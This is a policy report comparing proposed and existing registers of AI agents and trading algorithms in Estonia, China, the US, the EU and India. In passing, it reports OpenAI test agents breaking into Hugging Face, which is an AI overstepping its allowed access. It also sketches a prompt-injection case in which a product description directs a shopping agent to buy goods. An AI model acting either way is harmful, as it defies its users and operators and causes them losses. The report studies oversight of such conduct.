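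The aim is partly commercial. Suppose a travel company's agent is booking forty rooms through a hotel chain's agent, and different firms built the two. Today those firms' engineers might have to agree on how each agent will identify itself and what the other should check. With a common format for identity codes, the hotel's software could handle any agent that followed the standard. The state broadcaster expects companies to save on development and bring products to market sooner.

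China's national standards are either mandatory, with reference numbers that begin with GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. Companies may ignore a recommended standard unless a contract or another rule requires it. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. The agent standard is probably recommended, since Cao calls it a guideline and its advertised benefits are the sort that persuade companies to join voluntarily. Even so, most suppliers would have to comply if state-owned banks bought only agents that met the standard.

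China's 2026 policy on agents restricts what they may decide by sorting decisions into tiers, with some reserved for the user. It also provides for mandatory standards in certain sectors. An identity code could help enforce the rule that only the user makes the reserved decisions. For example, if a hotel's software requires a person to confirm any booking above a certain price, it needs a way to detect confirmations sent by a travel company's agent. But the code helps only if the agent uses it instead of sending the confirmation from a human employee's account.

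### What each number proves, and to whom

| Number | What it is attached to | What it can show | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian agent code | A person, for use by that person's agent | A service or authority can see for whom the agent acts, if the agent can prove that the code is its own | No, and the bill is not yet law |
| Chinese algorithm filing number | One company's recommendation algorithm | Users and officials can see that the company has filed | Yes, if the service can influence public opinion |
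| Chinese generative AI filing number | One company's public AI service | Users can see that the regulator accepted the filing | Yes, on the same condition |
| Chinese agent identity code | An agent | Another company's software can recognise the agent | Probably not |

The Estonian code identifies who sent the agent, which is the first thing a court would ask, while a Chinese filing number identifies the company that runs the service. The Chinese number is more useful if the fault lies in the service itself, for example if an assistant gives thousands of people the same dangerous medical advice. In that case, Estonia's register would show thousands of separate owners, none of whom would be to blame.

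The states also have different ways to stop an agent. Mari could withdraw her agent's mandate, and every service that checked the mandate would then refuse the agent. This protects her from her own agent, but it helps less when the agent is cheating a stranger with her approval. The Chinese regulator can act against a filed service whether or not its users agree, although suspending the service would affect all of them.

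### A central list of who runs which agent

Estonia's register would match names to codes, so it would reveal fairly little apart from who uses an agent. The records of what the agents do are more sensitive. Each time Mari's agent deals with a pharmacy, a bank or a school, it would leave its code in another log. Mari might log in to public services a few times a month, while an agent could query them hundreds of times a day. Anyone who combined the logs could learn far more about her health, debts and plans than they could from her own logins.

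Estonians were already arguing about how much data the state collects. In *Andmete ajastu valikud* (2026), a discussion in the Estonian parliament's journal, Madis Timpson calls data collection a political rather than a technical problem, because it helps to concentrate power. He thinks pride in the digital state has obscured how much the state gathers. Timpson was talking about state data in general, but a register of agents would add to that data.

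Estonia has a partial safeguard, an online "data tracker" that shows people which state bodies have looked at their data. It now covers 22 databases, and agencies take part voluntarily. In November 2026 the government approved a bill to extend it to about 300, including some that the police and the Internal Security Service use, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. If it covered the agent register, Mari could see that an official had looked up her code and ask why. But she would not learn of secret surveillance until the proceedings were over, and the tracker does not reduce the amount of data in the logs.

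The pairwise pseudonyms in the workshop design by Hadfield and her colleagues would reduce the risk, because the bank and the pharmacy would see different numbers for the same agent. The pseudonyms would fit poorly into the Estonian system, which works well because everybody uses the same number for the same person. The state could keep a table that translates between pseudonyms, but whoever controlled the table could still follow Mari's agent from one service to another.

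The objection has more force in China, where the Cybersecurity Law already requires many online services to verify their users' real names. An agent's identity code could therefore lead to a person through the account behind it, even if the code contained no name. With one framework for all agents, officials could more easily follow an agent from one company's service to the next. The filing rules show that the state takes a particular interest in services that can mobilise people. Someone who asked an agent to collect reports about a protest, or to contact others who were there, would have good reason to worry about who could read the logs.

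An Estonian who distrusts the register can decline to get a code. This option depends on banks and public services continuing to deal with agents that have no code. If Estonia later required them to reject such agents, as Hadfield's counterparty check would, the register would become much more effective, but people who wanted to use an agent could no longer avoid registering.

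## The 2026 US bills on agent registers and inventories

The AI AGENT Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would give companies an incentive to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Registered companies would gain the right to send their agents into the largest US online platforms on behalf of users.

Warner published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. He is the only sponsor, and the bill went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September two members of the House proposed the more modest Stop Rogue AI Act, which encourages organisations to list the agents on their own networks. Neither bill limits a model's capabilities, though other proposals do so for the companies that train the largest models.

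### What the AI AGENT Act would register

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers "custodial user agents", which are software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is a consumer service, such as a social network, online shop or personal finance app, that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year.

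The draft would register the providers of agents, although Warner's office advertises a registry of trusted agents. This avoids the problem of counting agents, since a company with a million running copies would file once. The draft lets the FTC decide what the registration form contains, and does not require a number for each agent or the name of its underlying model.

Suppose a start-up called Larder supplies an agent that does people's weekly grocery shopping. Larder registers with the FTC, which may accept Larder's own attestation that it meets the agency's terms. Dana, a customer, then tells a large online marketplace that Larder's agent may order for her. The marketplace must give the agent access through a dedicated interface, on the same terms as Dana herself.

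The FTC, or a certification body it recognises, has 180 days to evaluate Larder's registration. Larder can apparently start work before the evaluation ends, because the draft only requires it to register before its agent uses the interface. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) also describes the FTC as evaluating agents that have already registered. If the FTC instead treated a registration as incomplete until the evaluation ended, the register would become a licensing scheme with a wait of up to six months.

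The draft would allow, but not require, the FTC to recognise certification bodies. These bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the draft's own duties and check periodically whether agents meet those standards. If Larder held a valid certificate, the FTC would presume that it was complying unless there was evidence to the contrary. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single agent provider or platform, but it could still get 40% from each of two big platforms.

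### The link between the agent and a person

The draft Warner bill would direct the FTC to write rules that make a request on a user's behalf "verifiable" and let the user withdraw permission easily. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write standards for credentials that show what a user has allowed an agent to do. This is less than the requirement reported in CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, that providers link each agent to its human operator's identity.

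The marketplace would therefore know that Larder's agent was acting for Dana's account. It might not know who Dana was, depending on how carefully it had checked her identity when she opened the account. A bank has usually checked its customers' identities, but a social network may have only an email address. The FTC could write stricter rules, but the draft does not require it to.

### Loyalty, records and deregistration

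Once Dana has authorised it, the agent has duties that resemble those of a trustee. It must:

- protect her data, and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- not benefit itself at her expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or depart from her instructions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her on request;
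- not hand her authority to another company's AI system without her specific permission, and then only if that system accepts the same duties.

Dana cannot waive these duties, even by agreeing to Larder's terms of service. Larder could still charge her a subscription. According to Warner's office, it might also earn a commission from a coffee brand, but only if the commission did not lead the agent to buy coffee that suited Dana less well.

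The rule on handing over authority deals with a problem that Estonia's mandates leave open. Before Larder's agent could have another company's agent compare delivery prices, Dana would have to agree, and the second agent would owe her the same loyalty. The rule is less clear about copies that Larder runs itself, but it probably lets the agent start any number of them.

The records are mainly for Dana's benefit, and she may tell the agent to delete them. That is good for her privacy, but a fraudster could also use deletion to erase the agent's record of a dishonest instruction. The marketplace would keep its own logs of the orders, but an investigator would have trouble learning what the customer had told the agent to do.

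The FTC could deregister Larder if Larder or one of its agents violated these duties. It could also seek fines and would count each affected user as a separate violation. In later rules, the FTC would have to settle how long deregistration lasts and, as with Kettleby, how to stop the founders from registering again.

### May a platform refuse an unregistered agent?

Accounts conflict on this point. CyberScoop reported that the FTC "cannot bar platforms from using AI agent providers" that fall short of its standards, but Warner's office writes that only registered agents "shall be able to access large online platforms".

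Under the draft, providers must register before their agents use the interface, and users' right to bring in agents covers only those from providers that have done so. A platform "may revoke or deny access" to an agent whose provider has not registered. The marketplace may therefore refuse an unregistered agent, and Larder would break the law by sending one in.

But the draft does not require the marketplace to refuse the agent, so CyberScoop is right about the limits of the FTC's power over platforms. Warner's office describes the result it expects rather than a prohibition that platforms must enforce. Under Hadfield's proposal, the state could fine a business for dealing with an unregistered agent, whereas the draft lets the business choose whether to check the register.

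Platforms will often want to check agents. An agent that ignores advertisements and always picks the cheapest detergent costs a marketplace money, so the marketplace would welcome a lawful reason to keep it out. A platform has less reason to check an agent that brings in more in sales than it costs.

A platform needs a better reason to turn away a *registered* agent. It can do so if the agent repeatedly helps with fraud, if the customer has withdrawn permission, or if the agent fails the platform's privacy and security standards. In the last case the platform must report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal to the FTC.

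### Registration as the price of access

Under the draft, Larder would thus accept duties that cost it money in return for access to platforms that might otherwise favour their own assistants. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, compares the access rule with a 1968 decision that made US telephone monopolies let customers attach other companies' devices to the network. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, also traces the rule to Warner's 2019 bill to open up social networks, which Congress never passed.

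Werbach's register also rewards registration, but with limited liability, which shifts some losses to victims. Marketplace access doesn't shift losses to victims, and it gives the FTC a useful sanction, since a shopping agent that can't use the big shops loses most of its value. PolicyRisk's *Sammy's Law* describes another US bill with the same design, in which child-safety apps would register with the FTC before using platforms' interfaces. That bill's conditions are stricter, since the apps would need annual independent audits and would have to delete a child's data within five days after a family withdrew permission.

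The reward for registering motivates only those who want it. Kettleby's agent orders from a wholesaler, not a consumer platform with 50 million customers, so Kettleby could run that part of the business without registering. An agent that sends fraudulent emails or attacks computers could also operate without registering. It may fall outside the draft's definition too, because no user has authorised it in a documented and revocable way. When he introduced the bill, Warner cited the break-in by OpenAI's test agents at the AI company Hugging Face, but those agents were not shopping on anyone's behalf and would have had no reason to register.

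The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not address an agent that takes over the user's browser and visits a platform "as" the user. If Larder's agent did this with Dana's password, it would not use the special interface, and the condition attached to that interface might not apply. The marketplace could try to detect and block the agent, but as long as the browser route works, an unregistered agent can get much of the benefit of registering without accepting the duties.

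The draft has the opposite problem for people who run their own agents. Suppose Dana's brother downloads an open-weight model and has it do his shopping from his own computer. The draft counts him as a provider even if he is the agent's only user, so he would have to register with the FTC, safeguard his own data and keep records of what his agent did for him. It makes sense for a platform to know that his software is safe, but a duty of loyalty is less useful when the provider and the user are the same person. A short form for such users would be a better way to show platforms that their software is safe. Without one, most of them would presumably use the browser route.

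### Does the technology exist?

Goodman regards the publication of a discussion draft as a tacit admission that nobody can yet govern agents as the draft requires. The draft calls for reliable records, a way to revoke an agent's permission, and better privacy and security controls than exist today. Agents may not accurately record why they did something, and when several agents work together, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them.

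Loyalty is even harder. Dana wants cheap food that her children will eat, and perhaps none from a company she dislikes. The agent has to infer how she would weigh these wishes. If it buys the marketplace's own brand of pasta, it may have guessed wrongly or may be favouring the marketplace. Goodman expects such cases to be hard to tell apart.

The objection is stronger against the duty of loyalty than against the other requirements. The draft requires records of the agent's actions, not its reasons, and Larder can log every search and order with ordinary software. The marketplace can withdraw permission by rejecting the agent's credential, without stopping the program. Proving disloyalty usually requires evidence of the agent's reasons, although a pattern of choices can help. If Larder's agent chose the sponsored pasta in 9,000 of 10,000 baskets, the FTC would not need to know what happened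 inside the model.

Goodman thinks the bill could still work despite the missing technology, because government can force progress if it has the capacity, and Congress can support the development of auditing methods and standards. But NIST would have only 180 days to identify or write the standards, and the whole Act would take effect within a year of enactment. A register of providers could start on that schedule with simple credentials and action logs, but it would be better for the FTC to wait before deregistering any provider over a close question of loyalty.

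Goodman has more serious doubts about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire members of independent agencies. Goodman warns that the registration requirement may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. An agency that can exclude a company from the largest platforms could threaten to do so to companies the White House dislikes. A deregistered company could presumably go to court, but a start-up might run out of money first. Leaving the first decision to a certifier would help a little, and a fixed deadline for appeals would help more.

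### The concerns of platforms and small developers

Davis Wright Tremaine warns that requiring a platform to admit other companies' agents gives attackers another way in, and that agents are open to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take control of them. A seller could write a product description that tells Larder's agent to buy ten jars of honey. The bill only sets up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing losses from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. It does not settle whether Dana, the seller, the marketplace or Larder would pay for the honey.

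A related complaint is heavy traffic, since an agent might check the price of a television thousands of times an hour at the platform's expense. The draft lets platforms set limits and charge fees above them in proportion to the cost and risk. Platforms may also impose security standards, and no agent gets more access than its user has. These provisions address the traffic complaint reasonably well, but they do not settle who bears the losses. Congress should settle that before it requires platforms to admit agents.

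Some platforms could also lose advertising revenue, because an agent that acts only for Dana won't make impulse purchases. That is one of the bill's purposes. Platforms can reasonably ask for protection from attacks, but they have a weaker claim to protection from customers who bargain well.

Small developers, unlike large companies, may be unable to afford lawyers to register them, a certifier to inspect them and engineers to meet every platform's security standards. Each platform would write its own standards, so Larder might have to meet five sets to serve customers on five platforms. A platform that rejected Larder's agent could keep it out until Larder fixed the problem or won an appeal, and the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide.

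Larder could also face large fines, because US law allows a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of an FTC rule of this kind. If Larder misused the data of 10,000 customers, the maximum would exceed $500 million. The FTC would be very unlikely to demand that much from a start-up, but an investor might still ask about it.

Warner expects the bill to help small companies overall. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, a short summary of the bill, argues that start-ups would be able to "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". A platform that connects its own assistant would have to offer rival agents an equivalent connection. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) adds that a platform would break the rules if it changed its interface to undermine an authorised agent. For a company like Larder, which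 has no business if the marketplace shuts it out, this protection is probably worth more than the cost of registering. The benefit is smaller for somebody who gives away an agent and has no revenue to pay for compliance.

Much depends on whether the FTC allows self-attestation and keeps certification optional. Even then, certification would become compulsory in practice if platforms began to demand certificates as part of their security standards. Access rules may also be hard to enforce. Goodman notes that the EU has had difficulty enforcing comparable rules against Meta and Apple, and a start-up may not survive a long dispute.

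### The Stop Rogue AI Act: an inventory at home

The Stop Rogue AI Act is about the agents on an organization's own network, which a register of shopping agents does not cover. In a hospital, for example, an employee may have started an agent to sort email, and a supplier may have built another into the software for booking appointments.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, sponsor the bill. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives 9 September as the date of its introduction. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, NIST would have a year after enactment to publish standards and guidelines on how an organisation can:

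- keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent on its systems;
- verify who built and operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word;
- watch agents as they work, and detect prompt injection, data theft or behaviour outside their limits;
- cut off an agent's access at any time.

Software would search the hospital's network for agents and list each one it found. If it found that the booking agent could also read patients' test results, a security officer could remove that permission before anything went wrong. This would work without anyone having to register the agent, which is an advantage over Warner's bill. The inventory would also give the hospital the information it needed to register its agents if a register were created later.

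The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios, and Gottheimer's office describes their effect on organisations in general as "guidance". The bill's obligations fall on government and its suppliers. NIST must write the standards, and federal agencies and contractors must build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. NIST and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, must also add the standards to existing federal guidance. The hospital would have a duty only if a federal contract imposed one. If it kept no inventory, it would risk losing government business rather than being fined.

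This could still have a wide effect, because a software company that sells to the government may find it simpler to meet the standards in all its products. Insurers and courts might also treat the standards as a measure of reasonable care. But if the booking agent sent a patient's test results to a stranger, the patient could not look up the agent's operator in any public list.

The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, a security company; GoDaddy, which sells domain names; and Infoblox, which sells network services. Infoblox favours standards built on the domain name system, the internet's address book. A company could then publish its agents' details under its own web address, where others could look them up. The idea is sensible, and it would also benefit companies that sell domain names and the tools to manage them.

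### Filing duties and prior approval for frontier developers

Unlike Congress, New York has already passed a law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identifying the company and its owners. They must also publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat offenders.

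Unlike Warner's bargain, the filing duty gives a developer nothing in return for its statement, and the state relies on penalties. The revenue threshold exempts small developers, whereas Warner's bill would include Dana's brother. A New York official would learn from the filing who owns a company like OpenAI, but not who runs a particular shopping agent.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create the first federal registry of large frontier developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The list would be public, and the companies would have to disclose their owners to the Department of Commerce. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised version sets no binding federal safety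 standards.

Two other proposals lean towards licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called for a law to put independent monitors inside every AI company.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which no register does. Warner's July package contains an unrelated bill of the same name. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes that bill as a measure against AI-generated sexual images.

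Requiring approval before a model is released would affect some agents that never register. If officials refused to approve a model that was dangerously good at breaking into computers, nobody could lawfully build an agent on it, whether for Larder or for a criminal. But the government would have to judge every advanced model, and Guha and colleagues doubt that it has a standard for doing so. Refusing approval also would not stop people from using a model that somebody has already published for download.

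The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might help a seller who lost money because Larder's agent malfunctioned, a case Warner's bill does not address. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

| Measure | Who would file or keep a list | What officials could stop in advance | Status in early December 2026 |
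|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumer agents, with the FTC | Unregistered agents' use of the special interface, with platforms' help | Introduced in the Senate |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations, for themselves | Nothing, outside federal purchasing | Introduced in the House |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the state | Nothing, since no official approves the model | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
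| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers, with the Department of Commerce | Dangerous models | Introduced in the House, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developers seeking approval | Any advanced model without approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers under government evaluation | Dangerous models, and growth in capability that is too fast | Discussion draft |

The federal bills will lapse if they do not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though they could be introduced again in the next one. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats take the majority in January and that the coalition, Chamber of Progress, hopes they will pay more attention to consumer protection. That might favour Warner's bill, but Warner is its only sponsor so far, while the much weaker Stop Rogue AI Act already has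 a sponsor from each party.

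## Financial markets: identifiers for trading algorithms

None of the federal bills is law, so nobody knows how well their registers would work. Financial markets offer some evidence, because German exchanges have made firms identify their trading algorithms since 2014. A trading algorithm is a program that decides what to buy or sell, or how to place orders. The EU and India later adopted similar rules, while the US derivatives regulator proposed a register of automated traders and then abandoned it.

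Such rules are unusually easy to enforce on an exchange because only members and the clients they vouch for can send orders, and every order passes through the exchange's computers, which can reject it.

### Germany's algorithm flag

Germany's parliament passed the High-frequency Trading Act on 28 February 2013. High-frequency traders use programs that can send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. The Act licensed firms rather than their algorithms. It required high-frequency traders to apply for authorisation and imposed organisational duties on investment firms that trade by algorithm, according to *High-frequency trading* (2013), a notice from BaFin, the German financial regulator.

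The Act also introduced a flag, a number on each automated order that shows which algorithm produced it. Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide that the German derivatives exchange wrote for its members, explains why. When a person placed an order, supervisors could ask that person about it. Once programs placed the orders, knowledge of a strategy was spread across many people in the firm, and firms hesitated to explain it even to regulators. Supervisors also might not be able to reproduce a decision, because they had neither the program's logic nor the data it had used.

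A program needed an identifying number, or flag, if it set at least one of seven features of an order without human intervention: what to trade, whether to buy or sell, how much, the type of order, the price limit, the exchange, or when to send it. Firms had to give the number when they entered, changed or cancelled an order.

The state of Hesse, which supervises the Frankfurt exchanges, then had to decide what counts as one algorithm, just as a register of agents would have to decide how to count the eighteen Claudes. In its guidelines, it defined an algorithm as the whole decision path, meaning every automated step that shaped the order. Eurex gives the example of a program with five instructions that can run in different sequences. If an order passes through instructions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the firm might call the algorithm 12345. If an order passes through 5, 3, 4 and 1, that is a different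 algorithm, 5341. Five instructions allow 325 such paths, even if no path uses an instruction twice. The firm does not have to list them all in advance, because its software can store each new path when an order first takes it and assign it the next free number.

Eurex applied this principle to some practical cases:

- A program that bases its prices on a share's home market during opening hours, and on futures when that market is closed, needs two numbers.
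- A program that gets the same stock index from a new data vendor keeps its number.
- A system called "my trading" that runs two different strategies needs at least two numbers, even if the firm thinks of it as one program.
- A program whose instructions change, so that it behaves differently, needs a new number.

An order can still omit the number that identifies a client's algorithm. A broker that only forwards another member's automated order must pass on that member's number. But if the broker's own algorithm changes any of the seven features, the broker must send only its own number.

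### Testing, limits and the kill function

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), usually called MiFID II, extended the flag to the whole EU. Exchanges must be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm generated each order and who initiated it, and must give authorities this information on request. They must also be able to reject orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed set limits on price and volume, and to halt trading when a price moves sharply.

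Since 3 January 2018, firms have had to tell their supervisor that they trade by algorithm, according to BaFin's *Notification requirement for algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2018). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the detailed duties. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and have a person chosen by senior management approve it. The firm must also set limits on how many securities the algorithm may trade, on the price, value and number of its orders, on the positions it may build up, and on how many exchanges it may use. Once a year, the firm must review its systems and check that they can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the past six months.

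The firm must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel only some orders, it has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each one. ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, considers the function essential when an algorithm goes wrong. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, however, and an algorithm that is still running could send new orders a moment later. The regulation therefore also requires that the firm can switch off the algorithm where necessary.

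The kill function is faster and more precise than Hadfield's revocation, because the firm can stop one algorithm and leave the rest alone. But it works only if the firm is willing to stop its own program. If the firm is the wrongdoer, the exchange has to reject its orders.

### One order from algorithm to investigator

Suppose an investment firm called Brackwater manages Jonas's savings and may trade for him without asking. An algorithm that the firm calls PICK-7 decides to sell his 5,000 shares in a small shipping company. A second algorithm, SLICE-12, places the order. It also enters ten large orders to buy the same shares, which makes demand look strong and pushes up the price. It then sells Jonas's shares and cancels the ten orders. This is a form of market manipulation, because the buy orders were only for show.

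The exchange's surveillance staff notice the cancelled orders and alert the regulator, which asks for the records. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) prescribes what those records must contain. In the version the Commission originally adopted, the main fields for the sale would read as follows:

| Investigator's question | Field | What the record shows |
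|---|---|---|
| Which member sent the order? | 1 | Brackwater's 20-character company code |
| Did a client use the member's connection to send it? | 2 | No |
| For which client? | 3 | Jonas's national identifier |
| Who or what decided to sell? | 4 | PICK-7 |
| Who or what carried out the decision? | 5 | SLICE-12 |
| Was Brackwater trading for itself? | 7 | No, it acted in another capacity |
| When did each event happen? | 9 | Date and time, to fractions of a second |
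| Which order was it, and what happened to it? | 20 and 21 | The order's own code, and events such as entry or cancellation |
| Which completed trade did it lead to? | 48 | The trade's code |

The ten cancelled orders would show the same client and the same number in field 5. Because the client's identifier is the same at every firm, the investigator could also find out whether Jonas appeared in similar patterns at other firms.

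So far the investigator knows that SLICE-12 placed the orders, but only Brackwater knows what that name refers to. The firm itself assigns the number, under the EU article reproduced in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, a page of the UK regulator's handbook. The number must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, and the firm may not reuse it for another one. No public register lists what each number stands for.

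The investigator therefore writes to Brackwater, which must keep a record of every material change to its trading software, including who made it, who approved it and when. If the records show that an engineer added the ten buy orders in March and that her manager approved the change, the investigator can question them both. The number on the order was useful mainly because it led to these records. A register of AI agents that held only a number and an owner's name would help an investigator find the firm, but would be little help in finding out who there was responsible.

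Field 4 also misses some algorithms, because it names one only if the decision was made inside the exchange member. If Jonas let an AI agent on his own laptop choose the sale, and Brackwater merely carried out his instruction, field 4 would be blank. Field 3 would still identify Jonas, but nothing would show that a program had decided for him.

### What regulators learned from the flags

Soon after the German flag came into use in April 2014, Karsten Hiestermann, of the Hesse exchange supervisor, told a conference in London that between 90% and 95% of orders carried a flag. Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging* also quotes him saying that "we underestimated the difficulties" and that the quality of surveillance had suffered. He may have meant that the flags made surveillance worse, or he may equally have been describing the problem the flags were meant to solve, since Eurex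 had used almost the same words a few weeks earlier about automated trading in general.

The percentage is also hard to interpret because Eurex's rules required a flag only on automated orders, so some of the remaining 5% to 10% may have come from people. Either way, firms labelled an enormous flow of orders within weeks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to carry identifiers. The figure does not show how many manipulators the flags exposed, and Hiestermann said it was too early to quantify any findings. His office had bought new technology to analyse the data, but its staff still had to judge what the patterns meant. He said the data put them "into a position where they can ask questions".

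Some traders had expected the flagging rule to harm the market. FOW's *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* reported a concern that firms would move their business to exchanges without such a rule, where they could change their algorithms more freely. There was much less reason for this concern once the whole EU adopted the flag, although firms could still move to exchanges outside the EU.

The same article's more lasting objection is that even a minor change to an algorithm's settings can greatly alter how it trades, so regulators would struggle to say when it had become a new one. Twelve years later, in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA complained that firms and national authorities still did not agree on what "algorithm" or "trading strategy" meant. Some firms may treat their trading in many securities on many exchanges as a single strategy, while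 others may claim to have thousands. ESMA added that this makes it difficult to tell which strategy caused a disturbance, which the flag was meant to show, particularly when several algorithms run at once.

ESMA has somewhat better evidence on the limits. In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, it and national authorities examined how firms check orders before sending them. Most firms had built such checks into their trading, but practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA now expects firms to have "hard blocks" that stop any order above a set price, value or volume, and that traders cannot override. A hard block applies whichever algorithm sent the order, so it works even if the firm has numbered its algorithms badly.

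An Oxford thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), argues that algorithmic trading has not meaningfully added to the risk of market manipulation, contrary to one of the reasons for the whole EU regime. If that is right, the case for flags rests more on manipulation having become harder to investigate than on any new danger. That difficulty seems enough to justify a measure as cheap as putting a number on an order, but perhaps not some of the costlier duties.

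### India: numbers issued by the exchange

Whereas EU firms number their own algorithms, India has the exchange issue the numbers under a scheme for retail investors (private individuals). India's markets regulator, SEBI, announced the scheme on 4 February 2025 in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). Institutions had long been able to trade by algorithm through direct connections to the exchanges, and individuals increasingly wanted to do the same through their brokers' APIs, the interfaces that let one program send instructions to another.

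Moneylife's *SEBI Introduces New Framework for Safer Algo Trading for Investors* explains that all algorithmic orders that arrive this way must carry an identifier from the exchange. If a company sells an algorithm to investors, the law treats the broker as the principal and the company as the broker's agent. A customer with a complaint can therefore go to the broker, which is already supervised, instead of having to find a small software company.

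Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them with the exchange, through their broker, only if the algorithms send more than a set number of orders per second. SEBI lets a brokers' forum set that number in consultation with it. An investor may share a registered algorithm with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not with other investors, according to Tax Management India.

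A speed threshold keeps hobbyists out of the register, and it makes sense if the main danger is a program that floods the exchange with messages. But it works badly for agents built on language models. Under a threshold of ten orders per second, for example, an agent that reads the news for half a minute before each trade would not have to register, even if it managed its owner's entire savings or joined thousands of similar agents in buying the same small company's shares.

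SEBI also distinguishes "white box" algorithms from "black box" ones, whose logic the provider does not disclose (TaxGuru). A trading agent built on a language model would presumably count as a black box, since even its provider could not write down the rules it follows.

The scheme was meant to begin on 1 August 2025, but the exchanges published the detailed rules only on 22 July. After brokers and algorithm vendors asked for more time, SEBI postponed the start to 1 October and then extended the deadline again. Issuing identifiers took longer than the regulator had planned, even though every order in this market passes through a few exchanges.

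### Regulation AT: a US register that never opened

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures exchanges, proposed in December 2015 to register automated traders and to require access to their source code. It revised the plan, called Regulation AT, eleven months later. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) would have required a firm to register if it traded its own money by algorithm, in large volumes, through a direct connection to an exchange. CFTC staff described the threshold as an average of 20,000 trades a day, according to *CFTC Open Meeting on Supplemental Reg AT Proposal*, a summary by the financial industry association SIFMA.

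The CFTC estimated that the rules would cover about 120 firms, some of which it had already registered for other reasons. Commenters had feared that the 2015 version would reach thousands. A register of that size would have been easy to run. As under Warner's bill, it would have listed companies and left them to keep track of their own programs.

Most of the anger was about source code, which trading firms regard as their most valuable secret. The 2015 version would have required firms to keep their code in a repository that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena. The 2016 version allowed access only with a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners themselves. Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal* reports that Commissioner Giancarlo still objected, saying the special call was "an end-run-around the subpoena process" and would deprive the code's owners of due process.

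By 2020 the CFTC had different commissioners, who voted three to two to withdraw the plan. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected registration, access to code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required controls. Chairman Heath Tarbert objected that the plan assumed automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that it would have registered firms that held no customers' money and handled no customers' orders. He also noted that its list of controls dated from 2015 and that trading volumes had risen by more than half since then. He called the demand for source code the most problematic part.

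In its place, the CFTC proposed three principles for exchanges. An exchange would have to adopt rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to report significant disruptions to the CFTC. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who supported the change, believed that exchanges already did most of this out of self-interest.

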